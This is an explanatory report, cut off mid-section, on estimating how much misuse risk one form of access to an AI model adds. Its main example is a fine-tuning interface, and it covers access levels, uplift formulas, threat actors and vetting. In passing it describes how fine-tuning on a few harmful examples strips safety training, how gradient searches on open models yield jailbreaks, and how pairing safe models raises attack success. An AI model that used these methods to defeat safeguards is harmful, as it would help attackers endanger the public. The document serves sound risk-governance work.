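# Estimating the added misuse risk of a single form of AI model access

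## Forms of access to an AI model and the idea of marginal risk

AI developers control who may use a model and what each user may do with it. Most people only type a question and read the answer. A developer can also let outsiders see the probabilities behind the answer, watch the model's internal computations or train the model on new material. An affordance is a specific thing that an access arrangement lets a person do with a model. Many affordances that help researchers would also help people who mean harm. The added misuse risk of an affordance is how much more harm we should expect with it than without it.

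Suppose an outside safety researcher can already send questions to a closed model, meaning one that people can reach only through the developer's interface. The researcher now asks for a fine-tuning interface, which would let them continue the model's training on examples they choose. They want to find out whether a little extra training restores abilities that the developer tried to suppress. Someone with worse intentions could use the same interface to restore those abilities and cause harm with them. The developer may well know already that the model is dangerous in some hands, but it still needs to estimate how much danger the interface adds for a person who can already query the model, search the internet and download other models for free.

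### What an outsider can ask for

The simplest form of access is the filtered query, in which the user sends text and gets text back with the developer's safeguards in force. These safeguards block or deter harmful use, and they include training the model to refuse, classifiers that scan questions and answers for dangerous content, monitoring, and account bans. Auditors call this black-box access because they see only the inputs and outputs. According to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), it is typical of most current third-party evaluations. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers and reviewed published work to learn what access each kind of research needs. They found that querying alone was enough for many evaluations at the time. However, when a model refuses a request, evaluators can't see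 what it could have done.

A helpful-only query goes to a version of the model that developers keep for testing and that does not refuse requests. Evaluators want this access to measure what an attacker would get after defeating the refusals. Switching off the classifiers is a separate form of access, because a helpful-only model can still run with them on.

The next form of access is to token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could follow. An evaluator who sees these probabilities can calculate how likely a dangerous answer was. Without them, the evaluator has to estimate this by asking the same question many times and counting the dangerous answers.

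Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' political views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect suspicious examples, but one who can also see the activations can train a classifier to predict a user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, that is much better evidence that the model does not pander in this way than queries alone could provide.

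Gradients show how a small change in each parameter, or in each part of an input, would move the model toward or away from a chosen goal. Auditors use them to search efficiently for inputs that break the safeguards, and attackers can do the same. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient searches on an openly available model, so an attacker may not need the target's own gradients.

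The researcher has asked for fine-tuning access, which comes in several kinds. The simplest lets the researcher train the model to imitate example answers. Others allow training with rewards or with a custom loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. Auditors can use fine-tuning for elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools or further training. But Casper and colleagues point to several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training almost entirely. An attacker could therefore use it to get something close to a helpful-only model, which the developer never agreed to provide.

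The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and a person who holds a copy has the means to do everything above. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model. The developer can no longer withdraw it or see what people do with it. Running it still takes hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at eight high-end graphics processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers, while a much smaller distilled model from the Chinese company DeepSeek could run on a personal computer. An estimate of misuse risk needs to consider who can use the model well, since not everyone who can download it can do so.

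### Sorting access by depth

Casper and colleagues borrowed the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing to describe progressively deeper access to a model. They added outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data and other information about how the developer built the system. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expanded this into a taxonomy with three aspects: model access (what evaluators can do with the model), model information (training data, deployment settings, safeguards and the company's own test results) and time frame (how long evaluators have).

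The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and matched them to the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

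| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release; versions from different points in training; helpful-only version; the model's written reasoning; classifiers on or off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and topics left out of the training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; token probabilities; choice of sampling method; classifier responses | Substantial, such as a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
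| AL3 (white-box) | Full activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct access to the classifiers | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

In practice, outside evaluators have often had less time than either the top or the bottom row of the table calls for. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so elicitation stays shallow and a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. An attacker with two months of access to an interface can likewise try far more than one with two days.

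The levels are a useful shared vocabulary but a much weaker guide to misuse risk, because they rank access by depth, and depth is a poor measure of danger. The helpful-only model is at AL1, the lowest level, yet Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who turns malicious and uses that model to help with a cyberattack. Much of the risk they attach to the deeper levels is theft of the developer's property. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and gradients can help a rival reconstruct its parameters. Such theft is a different harm with different culprits, although it may lead to misuse later.

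Authors also draw the borders between levels differently. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues had put all fine-tuning under white-box. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopt AL1 to AL3 but move the model's raw written reasoning up to AL2. They also rate each type of access as a high, medium or low contributor to each of several security risks. Modifying a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, is the riskiest type overall in their ratings. But they rate both ordinary queries and modification "high" for the risk that someone bypasses the safeguards. Those two ratings don't show a developer what a fine-tuning interface would add to that risk when a researcher can already query the model.

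Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warned that describing access as a "spectrum" suggests that usefulness and danger grow steadily along it. They found little evidence on how much different styles of access add for particular tasks. Their first recommendation was to run the usual tests of dangerous abilities and resistance to attack separately for each style of access.

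### Absolute and marginal risk

The absolute risk of a scenario is the total expected harm in it. Marginal uplift is the increase in expected harm, or in a stated proxy such as the rate of successful attacks, when a developer adds one affordance and everything else stays the same. The baseline is the situation without the affordance.

Absolute risk and marginal risk can rank two models differently. Suppose that attackers of a certain type, using filtered queries to one model along with whatever else they can find, would succeed in 20 of 100 attempts at some harmful task, and that a fine-tuning interface would raise this to 23. With a second, weaker model, the interface would raise successes from 1 to 9. If every success does the same harm, the first model carries the larger absolute risk with the interface in place, but the interface adds only 3 successes for that model, compared with 8 for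 the second. A developer who compared only the totals would refuse the request for fine-tuning access to the first model, even though granting the request for the second would add more risk.

In AI policy, the idea owes its currency largely to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large models that serve as a base for many applications, and the dispute at the time was whether companies should publish the weights of theirs. One side pointed out that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. The other side replied that the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues argued that such disputes could not end while nobody stated the point of comparison. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond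 closed models or older technologies such as web search. Their framework, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security, asks an analyst to work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
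4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, that is, of what open models add once the existing risk and defences are on the table.
5. Assess how easily society could defend against the new risk, including with help from the models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in all but the one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Most of the studies described their threat clearly, but they tended to lack the comparison needed to show marginal risk, and four offered no evidence of it. A study of personalised scam emails did not examine whether messages written by a model would get past email services' existing filters. One on propaganda showed that models make it cheaper to write, but left out the cost of spreading it, which Kapoor and colleagues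 expected to be larger. A study of pandemic pathogens made no comparison with what a determined person could find online. It also accepted the safeguards of closed models without examining how far jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) or fine-tuning could defeat them.

According to Kapoor and colleagues, an incomplete study may still be correct, but it does not show on its own that open models increase the risk. The gaps also give no reason to think that the increase is small.

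Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to two risks and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for the job, defenders could use the same models, and closed models could also do the work. In their example, both ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 detected the same flaw in a piece of code. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person and run them on a laptop, and the guardrails that closed services can enforce were easy to get around. Both judgements date from February 2024. The one on cybersecurity in particular depended on what models could do at the time, and Kapoor and colleagues expected such judgements to change as models and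 defences improved.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the idea in a report to the president on open weights, and made the test stricter. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights that developers had already released. The agency added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. People disagree about which of these comparisons should set the baseline, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

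The framework does not weigh risks against benefits, so it is not enough to decide whether to grant the researcher's request, and it covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of. It also treats the release of weights as a single event, even though releasing them provides every form of access at once. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for other comparisons, such as open release against access through a developer's interface, and they warned against assuming that the interface is safe, since users had already bypassed safeguards there by fine-tuning. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale when comparing a closed model that has a fine-tuning interface with the same model without one.

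An estimate for a single form of access has four parts: the actor who might misuse it, the baseline of what that actor could do without it, the time, money and skill an attack requires, and the success rate with and without the access. Published access policies rarely put figures on these. For the fine-tuning request, the developer would have to say who might end up with the researcher's login, what that person could already get from an open-weight model, how many hours and dollars an attack using fine-tuning would take, and how much more often it would succeed than an attack without it.

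## Defining the added risk of a single form of access

The developer weighing the request for a fine-tuning interface has to compare two situations that differ only in that interface. In symbols, the comparison is:

U(a | S) = V(S with a) − V(S)

The letter a stands for the affordance, here the fine-tuning interface. S is everything the actor can already use, including filtered queries to the model, search engines, open-weight models, rented computers and the actor's own skill. V(S) is the expected harm if the actor has S and makes the best use of it. U(a | S) is the marginal uplift from adding a when the actor already has S.

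Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, weighted by their probabilities. An attack with a 1% chance of doing $50 million of damage has an expected harm of $500,000. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the expected harm from a type of attack using four factors: the number of actors who attempt it, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose ten groups each try twice a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. Then V(S) is 10 × 2 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $2 million a year. If the fine-tuning interface raises the success rate to 3% and changes nothing else, the expected harm rises to $3 million a year, an uplift of $1 million a year.

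Because only the success rate changes in this example, the developer could report the uplift as one percentage point and leave out the number of groups and the damage, which are usually harder to estimate. This shortcut fails if the affordance attracts new attackers, lets attackers try more often or makes each successful attack more damaging. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider all of these effects, including whether AI help would lead less skilled people to try.

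The affordance *a* includes the terms on which the developer grants it. For example, a fine-tuning interface on which the developer screens all training data is a different affordance from one without screening, and needs its own estimate.

### Why the answer depends on what the actor already has

An affordance's uplift is defined only relative to some S, the access a person already has. The fine-tuning interface may add a great deal of uplift for a person who has only filtered queries, but almost none for someone who already runs an equally capable open-weight model and can fine-tune it at home. A developer's claim that an interface "adds little risk" is therefore incomplete unless it describes S.

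Developers do not agree on the baseline for measuring marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found them using human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Two developers could therefore report the same small increase in risk and mean quite different things by it.

S also changes over time, sometimes because of the developer's own decisions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to re-test the affected parts of a system after a material change, such as a change in its tools or release method. If the developer in our example later lets the model browse the web and run programs, its old estimate for fine-tuning no longer applies.

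In this formula, U is never below zero for an attacker who makes the best use of everything available, because that attacker can always ignore a useless affordance. But real attackers can waste weeks on a tool that doesn't help them, so an experiment may find that people did worse with the affordance than without it.

### When two forms of access interact

Suppose a developer is considering two affordances, fine-tuning and tools (letting the model browse the web and run programs). The success rates of some attacker, which are invented, are as follows:

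| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 2% | 4% |
| With fine-tuning | 3% | 8% |

If the developer grants fine-tuning first, success rises by 1 percentage point, from 2% to 3%. If the attacker already has the tools, fine-tuning raises success by 4 points, from 4% to 8%. Tools add 2 points if they come first and 5 if they come last. The total increase is 6 points in either order.

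If the two affordances did not interact, they would add 1 and 2 points in either order and raise the success rate to 5%. The actual rate is 8%, so 3 points come from the combination. Epidemiologists call this figure the interaction contrast. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* defines it as the risk with both factors, minus the risk with each factor alone, plus the risk with neither. In this example, it is 8 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 3 points.

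An analyst who compares ratios instead of differences can miss an interaction that matters. If success with both affordances were 6%, fine-tuning would multiply the success rate by 1.5 with or without the tools, so the ratios would show no interaction. But fine-tuning would add 1 percentage point without the tools and 2 with them, or twice as many extra successful attacks. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* notes that differences are considered more relevant than ratios in disease prevention because they are better suited to deciding where to direct treatment. The same argument applies to access, since the developer wants to know how much harm a decision would add.

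Affordances can also overlap. A helpful-only model and a fine-tuning interface both offer a way past refusals, so whichever comes second may add little risk. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* (Ferguson and O'Connell, 2024) gives a medical example, using a simulated dataset based on a study of strokes. In that dataset, eliminating smoking alone would prevent 11.3% of strokes, and eliminating high blood pressure alone would prevent 26.9%. Eliminating both would prevent 37.5%, slightly less than the sum of 38.2%, because either step alone would prevent some of the same strokes.

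Any rule that judges requests one at a time works poorly when affordances interact. Suppose a company refuses every affordance that adds more than 3 points. If fine-tuning is requested first, the company grants it and then refuses tools, which would now add 5 points. If tools are requested first, it does the reverse. Worse, two teams might review the requests in the same week, each against the current arrangement. They would find increases of 1 point and 2 points, approve both, and expect a total of 3 when the true total is 6. A limit on the total increase from a fixed starting point would avoid both problems.

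### Averaging over the orders

Since the order in which the developer grants the affordances is partly an accident, it is tempting to average over all possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out this average for games in which players gain by cooperating. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, imagines the players arriving in random order. Each player's value is the average amount that the player adds to the group already there:

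value of i = average of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

Here i is a player, P is the set of players who arrived before i, and v is what a group can earn by itself. For access, the players are the affordances, and v is the increase in success over the 2% starting rate.

Two affordances can be added in only two orders. Fine-tuning adds 1 point if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, an average of 2.5. Tools add 2 points if added first and 5 if added second, an average of 3.5. The averages sum to 6, the whole increase, so they are useful for dividing up a total, for example if a company wants to split the cost of monitoring between the teams that asked for each affordance. The last-added figures, 4 and 5, sum to 9 because they count the interaction twice.

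A developer should use the last-added figure whenever everything else in S is settled and only one affordance is in question. If the researcher's tools are already in place and will stay, granting fine-tuning adds 4 points, and withdrawing it removes 4 points. The Shapley average of 2.5 is the wrong figure for this decision because half its weight comes from the case in which the researcher has no tools, which is not an option the developer is considering.

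The average can also be too high, as it is in Ferguson and O'Connell's stroke data. In a population already free of smoking and high blood pressure, eliminating diabetes would prevent a further 2.3% of the original number of strokes, while the average for diabetes over all orders is 3.9%. Ferguson and O'Connell suggest using the sequential figure for health programmes that tackle one cause after another. The average can therefore understate the effect of the next step when affordances strengthen each other, and overstate it when they overlap.

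The last-added figure can also mislead when forms of access can replace each other. In one of Shapley's examples, some players own a right-hand glove and others a left-hand glove. A pair is worth $1, and a single glove is worth nothing. With two right gloves and one left, Shapley assigns about 67 cents to the owner of the left glove and about 17 cents to each of the others. But the last-added figure for either right glove is zero, because the other right glove can complete the pair. Similarly, a developer might offer two interchangeable ways past the refusals, each dangerous only together with the tools. If the developer reviewed them separately, it would find that withdrawing either one achieves nothing, and it might keep both. Withdrawing both would remove all the added risk, so affordances that can replace each other need to be reviewed together.

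The average also takes more work to estimate, which is another reason to avoid it unless someone needs it. Ferguson and O'Connell point out that an analyst can calculate it from the result for every combination of factors, without estimating every order separately. Ten factors have more than 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 combinations, counting the one with no factors. That number is manageable for a statistical model of disease, but much less so when people must attempt an attack under test conditions for each combination. Even four affordances would require 16 test arrangements, whereas the last-added figure for one affordance requires two.

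### Capability, weak safeguards and the whole package

A model's capability score is one input to V, but people often cite capability as if it were the risk of giving access to the model. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies mostly set their limits as capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra precautions, and these often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. By contrast, the US aviation regulator limits the probability of harm itself, requiring that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Murray and colleagues turn a capability score into a probability by telling experts the hardest task a model can do and asking how likely a crime group with full access to the model is to complete a particular step of an attack.

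A capability test can also miss the effect of access entirely. If evaluators fine-tuned the model to get its best performance, the score doesn't show how much of that performance a user could reach through filtered queries, so it would be the same whether the interface added a great deal or nothing.

Weak safeguards don't necessarily mean a large uplift. If a test shows that users get past a model's refusals in 60% of attempts, but the answers are no better than what they could find in a library, the uplift is close to zero. Strong safeguards don't guarantee a small uplift either. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open-weight model on harmless answers from a well-guarded one closed about 40% of the gap in a dangerous skill between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

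The effect of a safeguard is the difference between what risk managers call inherent risk, the level before any precautions, and residual risk, the level that remains after them. Suppose that monitoring would cut the success rate with fine-tuning and tools from 8% to 5%, but would have no effect on attackers who have only the tools, who succeed 4% of the time. The 3-point reduction measures how well the monitoring works. Granting the researcher's request for fine-tuning would still carry an uplift of 1 point, the difference between 5% and 4%.

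The risk of the whole package is the easiest of these quantities to confuse with marginal uplift, because many authors call it marginal risk. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI and estimates how much harm is added when all of them use it fully. This is a valid comparison of two situations, but it covers every affordance at once. Estimates for a release of weights, such as OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), also cover every affordance at once. In the invented example, the package adds 6 points, but we can't tell from that total that fine-tuning adds 1 point if it is added before the tools and 4 if it is added after them.

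### Hard cases for the definition

Some affordances are dangerous only in combination with others. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) measured an extreme case in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*: a well-guarded model and a weaker open one each succeeded at a harmful coding task at most about 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. The formula can represent this, since the uplift from access to the guarded model is near zero if S lacks the weaker model and about 40 percentage points if S includes it. Knowing what belongs in S is harder for the developer, because the other model may be one that another company has yet to release. An affordance that adds no risk in March could therefore add a lot by June.

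Comparing only success rates misses the harm an affordance can add by making attacks faster. In the earlier example, ten groups each try twice a year, with a 2% success rate and $5 million of damage per success. Suppose an affordance halves the time an attempt takes, and each group now tries four times a year. The success rate doesn't change, but expected harm doubles from $2 million to $4 million a year. This uplift of $2 million is twice what the fine-tuning interface added by raising the success rate to 3%. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attempts separately, partly to capture faster attacks. Whether attackers would use the time they save for more attempts is an empirical question. Some may have only one target, and for them speed matters mainly if they would otherwise have given up or been caught, which is a reason to model success as a function of time spent.

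An affordance may also help defenders. Kapoor and colleagues describe how language models increase the coverage of automated software testing and how Google uses them to explain what a piece of malware does. Suppose yearly harm is $10 million without an affordance, $13 million if only attackers use it, and $8 million if defenders use it too. The gross uplift, which holds the defenders' tools fixed, is $3 million. The net uplift, which lets both sides use the affordance, is minus $2 million. U(a | S), as defined above, is a gross uplift because only the actor gains a and everything else stays the same.

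Either the gross or the net figure can be correct, but a developer has to say which one it is reporting. For a fine-tuning interface that goes only to a few vetted researchers, the gross figure is the better starting point. Most defenders would never use the interface and would benefit only if the research led to better safeguards, which might take months or never happen. Even for tools that everyone can use, the defensive benefit depends on people adopting them. When Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated vulnerability search to be low, they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. A developer that publishes only a net figure hides such assumptions. It would do better to report the gross uplift and the expected defensive benefit separately, with the evidence for each. Even the net figure leaves out benefits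 other than reduced harm, such as the scientific value of the research.

Finally, an affordance may expose the developer's secrets without helping any attacker. For example, token probabilities might reveal a model's architecture. If V counts only harm from misuse, the gross uplift is zero, and so is the net uplift unless defenders gain something. If V counts every kind of harm, the developer's commercial loss makes the gross uplift positive, but the net uplift for society would be smaller because a rival gains part of what the developer loses. Analysts should report commercial loss separately from misuse risk. Otherwise, a company could refuse access to protect its business and call the refusal a safety measure. The misuse estimate should still include the exposure of secrets that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator's fine-tuning datasets and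 methods for bypassing safeguards, which could aid misuse if they leaked.

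## Who might misuse the access, and how they would come to have it

An affordance's uplift depends on the skills and tools a person already has, so an estimate has to specify the actor. Someone who has never trained a model would not know what to do with the researcher's fine-tuning interface. It could make the difference between failing and succeeding for someone who can put together a set of training examples but has no model this good to train.

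The experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* considered attackers at roughly the level of an organised cybercrime group. The baseline assumed that such attackers already succeed 60% of the time at one step, getting into the target's network. The experts repeatedly cited this figure as a reason to expect little improvement from AI, and it leaves at most 40 percentage points to gain. A beginner who starts at 2% has far more room to improve but may lack the skill to do so.

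Companies' safety policies are often vague about who the attacker would be. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Several others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them. The start-up Magic's policy was unusually concrete, describing an attacker who has the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate and spends three months and $1 million on computing. Zhang argues that companies' figures for added risk can't be compared if the companies assume different attackers.

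### Motive, skill, money and time

A usable description of an actor gives their motive, skill, budget and available time. Motive determines which harm they would attempt and how hard they would try. Someone who wants money may switch to an easier crime if the model keeps refusing, while someone with an ideological target may keep trying for months.

Zhang's taxonomy describes potential attackers by six attributes and leaves out motive. The attributes are skill with AI models, knowledge of the harmful field, the structure of the group, the equipment it can already use (such as a laboratory), budget, and time. Budgets range from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Evaluators should run a test differently depending on which attacker they have in mind. A model that solves a task once in 100 tries is useful to an attacker who can try 100 times,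 but evaluators modelling a hurried amateur should perhaps allow only five tries.

According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), the gain also differs between types of actor. People working alone mainly get information and help with troubleshooting, but they still lack hands-on skill. Groups can pool their skills and equipment to act on the same information. States may gain less relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement can matter more in absolute terms when specialists with good laboratories use it. Insiders are a special case because they are already past the identity checks.

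Two published studies assume very different threat actors. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep misuse risk low, and it assumes a novice. OpenAI's researchers chose a much stronger adversary for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which studies what people could do with the gpt-oss model after its release.

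| | Clymer and colleagues' novice | OpenAI's adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | To cause large-scale harm | To get the most dangerous performance out of the model in biology or cybersecurity |
| Skill | Little or no experience in the relevant field | Expertise in machine learning; can collect training data on harmful tasks but cannot build a comparable model from scratch |
| Money | Less than $30,000 | A computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars |
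| Time | More than two weeks per attempt | No limit given |

The adversary has more than 30 times the novice's budget, but the larger difference is in skill. OpenAI's researchers noted that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would probably have, so their results help set an upper bound on what a novice could achieve. An upper bound is useful for deciding whether to release weights, because the developer can't take them back. It is much less useful for estimating how many ordinary users could cause harm with a public chatbot.

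A fine-tuning interface could in principle help a novice a great deal, since the developer supplies both the model and the computers, but only if the novice could work out what to train the model on. OpenAI's adversary can already fine-tune an open-weight model, so the interface adds only what the closed model does better, and the developer can monitor how it is used.

The researcher who asked for access fits neither definition. That person knows machine learning, probably has little money to spend on an attack, has months to work, and has a legitimate reason to send the developer strange requests. Someone who stole the researcher's login could be quite different.

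### Three routes from a restricted grant to harm

Once the developer grants the interface, the researcher could misuse it, someone else could get into the researcher's account, or knowledge gained through the interface could reach people who attack the public model. The added harm is a sum over these routes:

added harm per year = sum of (attempts per year × rise in success rate × damage per success)

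If the researcher misuses the access or someone steals an account, the relevant attempts are those made with the interface itself. If knowledge leaks, they are attempts on the public model by people who never had the interface. There may be many more of these attempts, so even a tiny rise in their success rate can matter.

There seems to be no public count of vetted AI researchers who have abused their access. Charnock and colleagues, who raised the possibility of a malicious evaluator, do not estimate how often this happens. Developers do publish cases involving ordinary accounts. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts whose users were trying to develop malware and appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. Such a case proves that misuse happens, but to calculate a rate we would also need the number of users and the number of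 undetected cases.

Other fields have vetted people for longer. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, had 8,599 active security assessments of individuals in 2023 and 8,902 in 2024, and it recorded no thefts in either year. This is encouraging, but the figures include only thefts that someone noticed and reported, and a vial in a locked freezer is easier to keep track of than a model's answers. Rare cases can also be very serious. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

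Many violations by approved people are not malicious. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shares genetic research data with approved scientists, and its *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists 38 cases between 2007 and July 2018. In one, an institution submitted data from a participant who had withdrawn from the study, and 49 approved users downloaded the dataset. A developer that used 38 as a count of deliberate misuse would be including honest mistakes.

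There is more evidence on stolen accounts, but it mostly concerns ordinary users. IBM (2026) reported that malware exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT logins in 2025. Okta, which sells login security, examined data stolen by malware from 5,871 computers and released online in August 2026. It found login tokens for Anthropic's services in the data from 404 of the computers, or about 7%. These tokens can keep a user signed in without a password. Of the 561 different tokens, 164 had not yet expired.

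The 7% is a share of computers that were already infected, so it is not the chance that a particular researcher will lose control of an account. Vetted researchers may be more careful than most users, and the developer can require stricter login checks. But a thief who knows what the account can do has more reason to try to steal it.

An outsider may be able to get in through a software vulnerability instead of a stolen login. According to TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026), Verizon's annual report attributes 13% of data breaches to stolen credentials and 31% to software vulnerabilities. An estimate of the risk from outsiders should therefore include weaknesses in the developer's and its contractors' systems.

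In April 2026, outsiders got into Mythos, an Anthropic model restricted to about 40 companies. The model is unusually good at finding security flaws. A handful of people in a private online chat reportedly got in on the day of the announcement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). They were still using the model when the news broke, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. The case is partly a breach by an approved person and partly unauthorised use by others, so an analyst has to take care not to count it under both routes.

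The security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that a leak became more likely with every person added. If each of n people has an independent chance q of losing control of their access in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which rises with n. With an invented q of 0.1%, it is about 1% for 10 people and about 95% for 3,000. A leak is therefore much less likely if a developer approves our researcher as one of ten people than if it opens the interface to every employee of 40 companies.

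Knowledge of how to get past a model's safeguards can leak and cause harm without a malicious researcher or a thief. A researcher may publish it, tell colleagues or store it carelessly, and someone else may then try it on the public version. Clymer and colleagues point out that people who find and share jailbreaks may not intend harm but still help people who do. They simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, expected harm took three months to pass the developer's limit, which would leave time for a repair. An attack that takes only a few days would leave much less time.

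No one seems to have measured how often knowledge from restricted access leads to attacks on public models. An estimate should count only what outsiders would not soon have discovered. The developer may also fix a weakness before anyone exploits it, since developers often give researchers access to find weaknesses.

### What vetting changes

Vetting means checking who applicants are, where they work and why they want the access. It mainly reduces the number of attempts, because it keeps out some people who would misuse the interface and discourages others from applying. A malicious person who passes gets the same interface they would have had without vetting, so they are about as likely to succeed on each attempt.

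Clymer and colleagues model the number of attempts separately from the chance that an attempt succeeds, which they average over how long different attackers keep trying. If vetting cut the number of attempts from 10 to 1 a year and changed nothing else, the risk would fall by 90%.

Vetting may reduce the added harm by less than it reduces the number of attempts, because it also changes who is left. Suppose 90 novices and 10 experts would each make one attempt a year, and the interface adds 1 percentage point to a novice's chance of success and 10 points to an expert's. Without vetting, the interface adds 1.9 expected successes a year: 0.9 from novices and 1 from experts. If vetting keeps out every novice and half the experts, the five remaining attempts add 0.5. Attempts fall by 95%, but the added harm falls by only about 74%. A check that asks for a university post and a publication record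 could easily have this effect, since the malicious people who pass it are the more capable ones.

Identity checks can also affect the chance of success when anyone can open an account. Clymer and colleagues argue that the checks make it harder for a banned user to come back, so each ban delays the attacker. For our researcher, a ban would probably end the access altogether and cut attempts short. But the developer has to notice the misuse first, and it may watch someone it has vetted less closely.

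Vetting protects much less against theft and leaked knowledge, because a thief is never vetted and an honest researcher can still be careless. Stricter logins, a small number of users and rules about publication are better suited to those routes.

The number of people refused access is weak evidence of how well vetting works. The Federal Select Agent Program denied access to only 18 people in 2024. Few dangerous people may apply because they expect to fail, but the number would also be low if the check missed those who did apply.

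### Whether help to novices or to experts matters more

The best argument for concentrating on novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a large scale if they could. A population of 300 million would include 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 people with doctorates in biology would include 0.2 on average. If they all made the same number of attempts and each success did the same damage, the two groups would add equally to the risk only if the access raised an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's.

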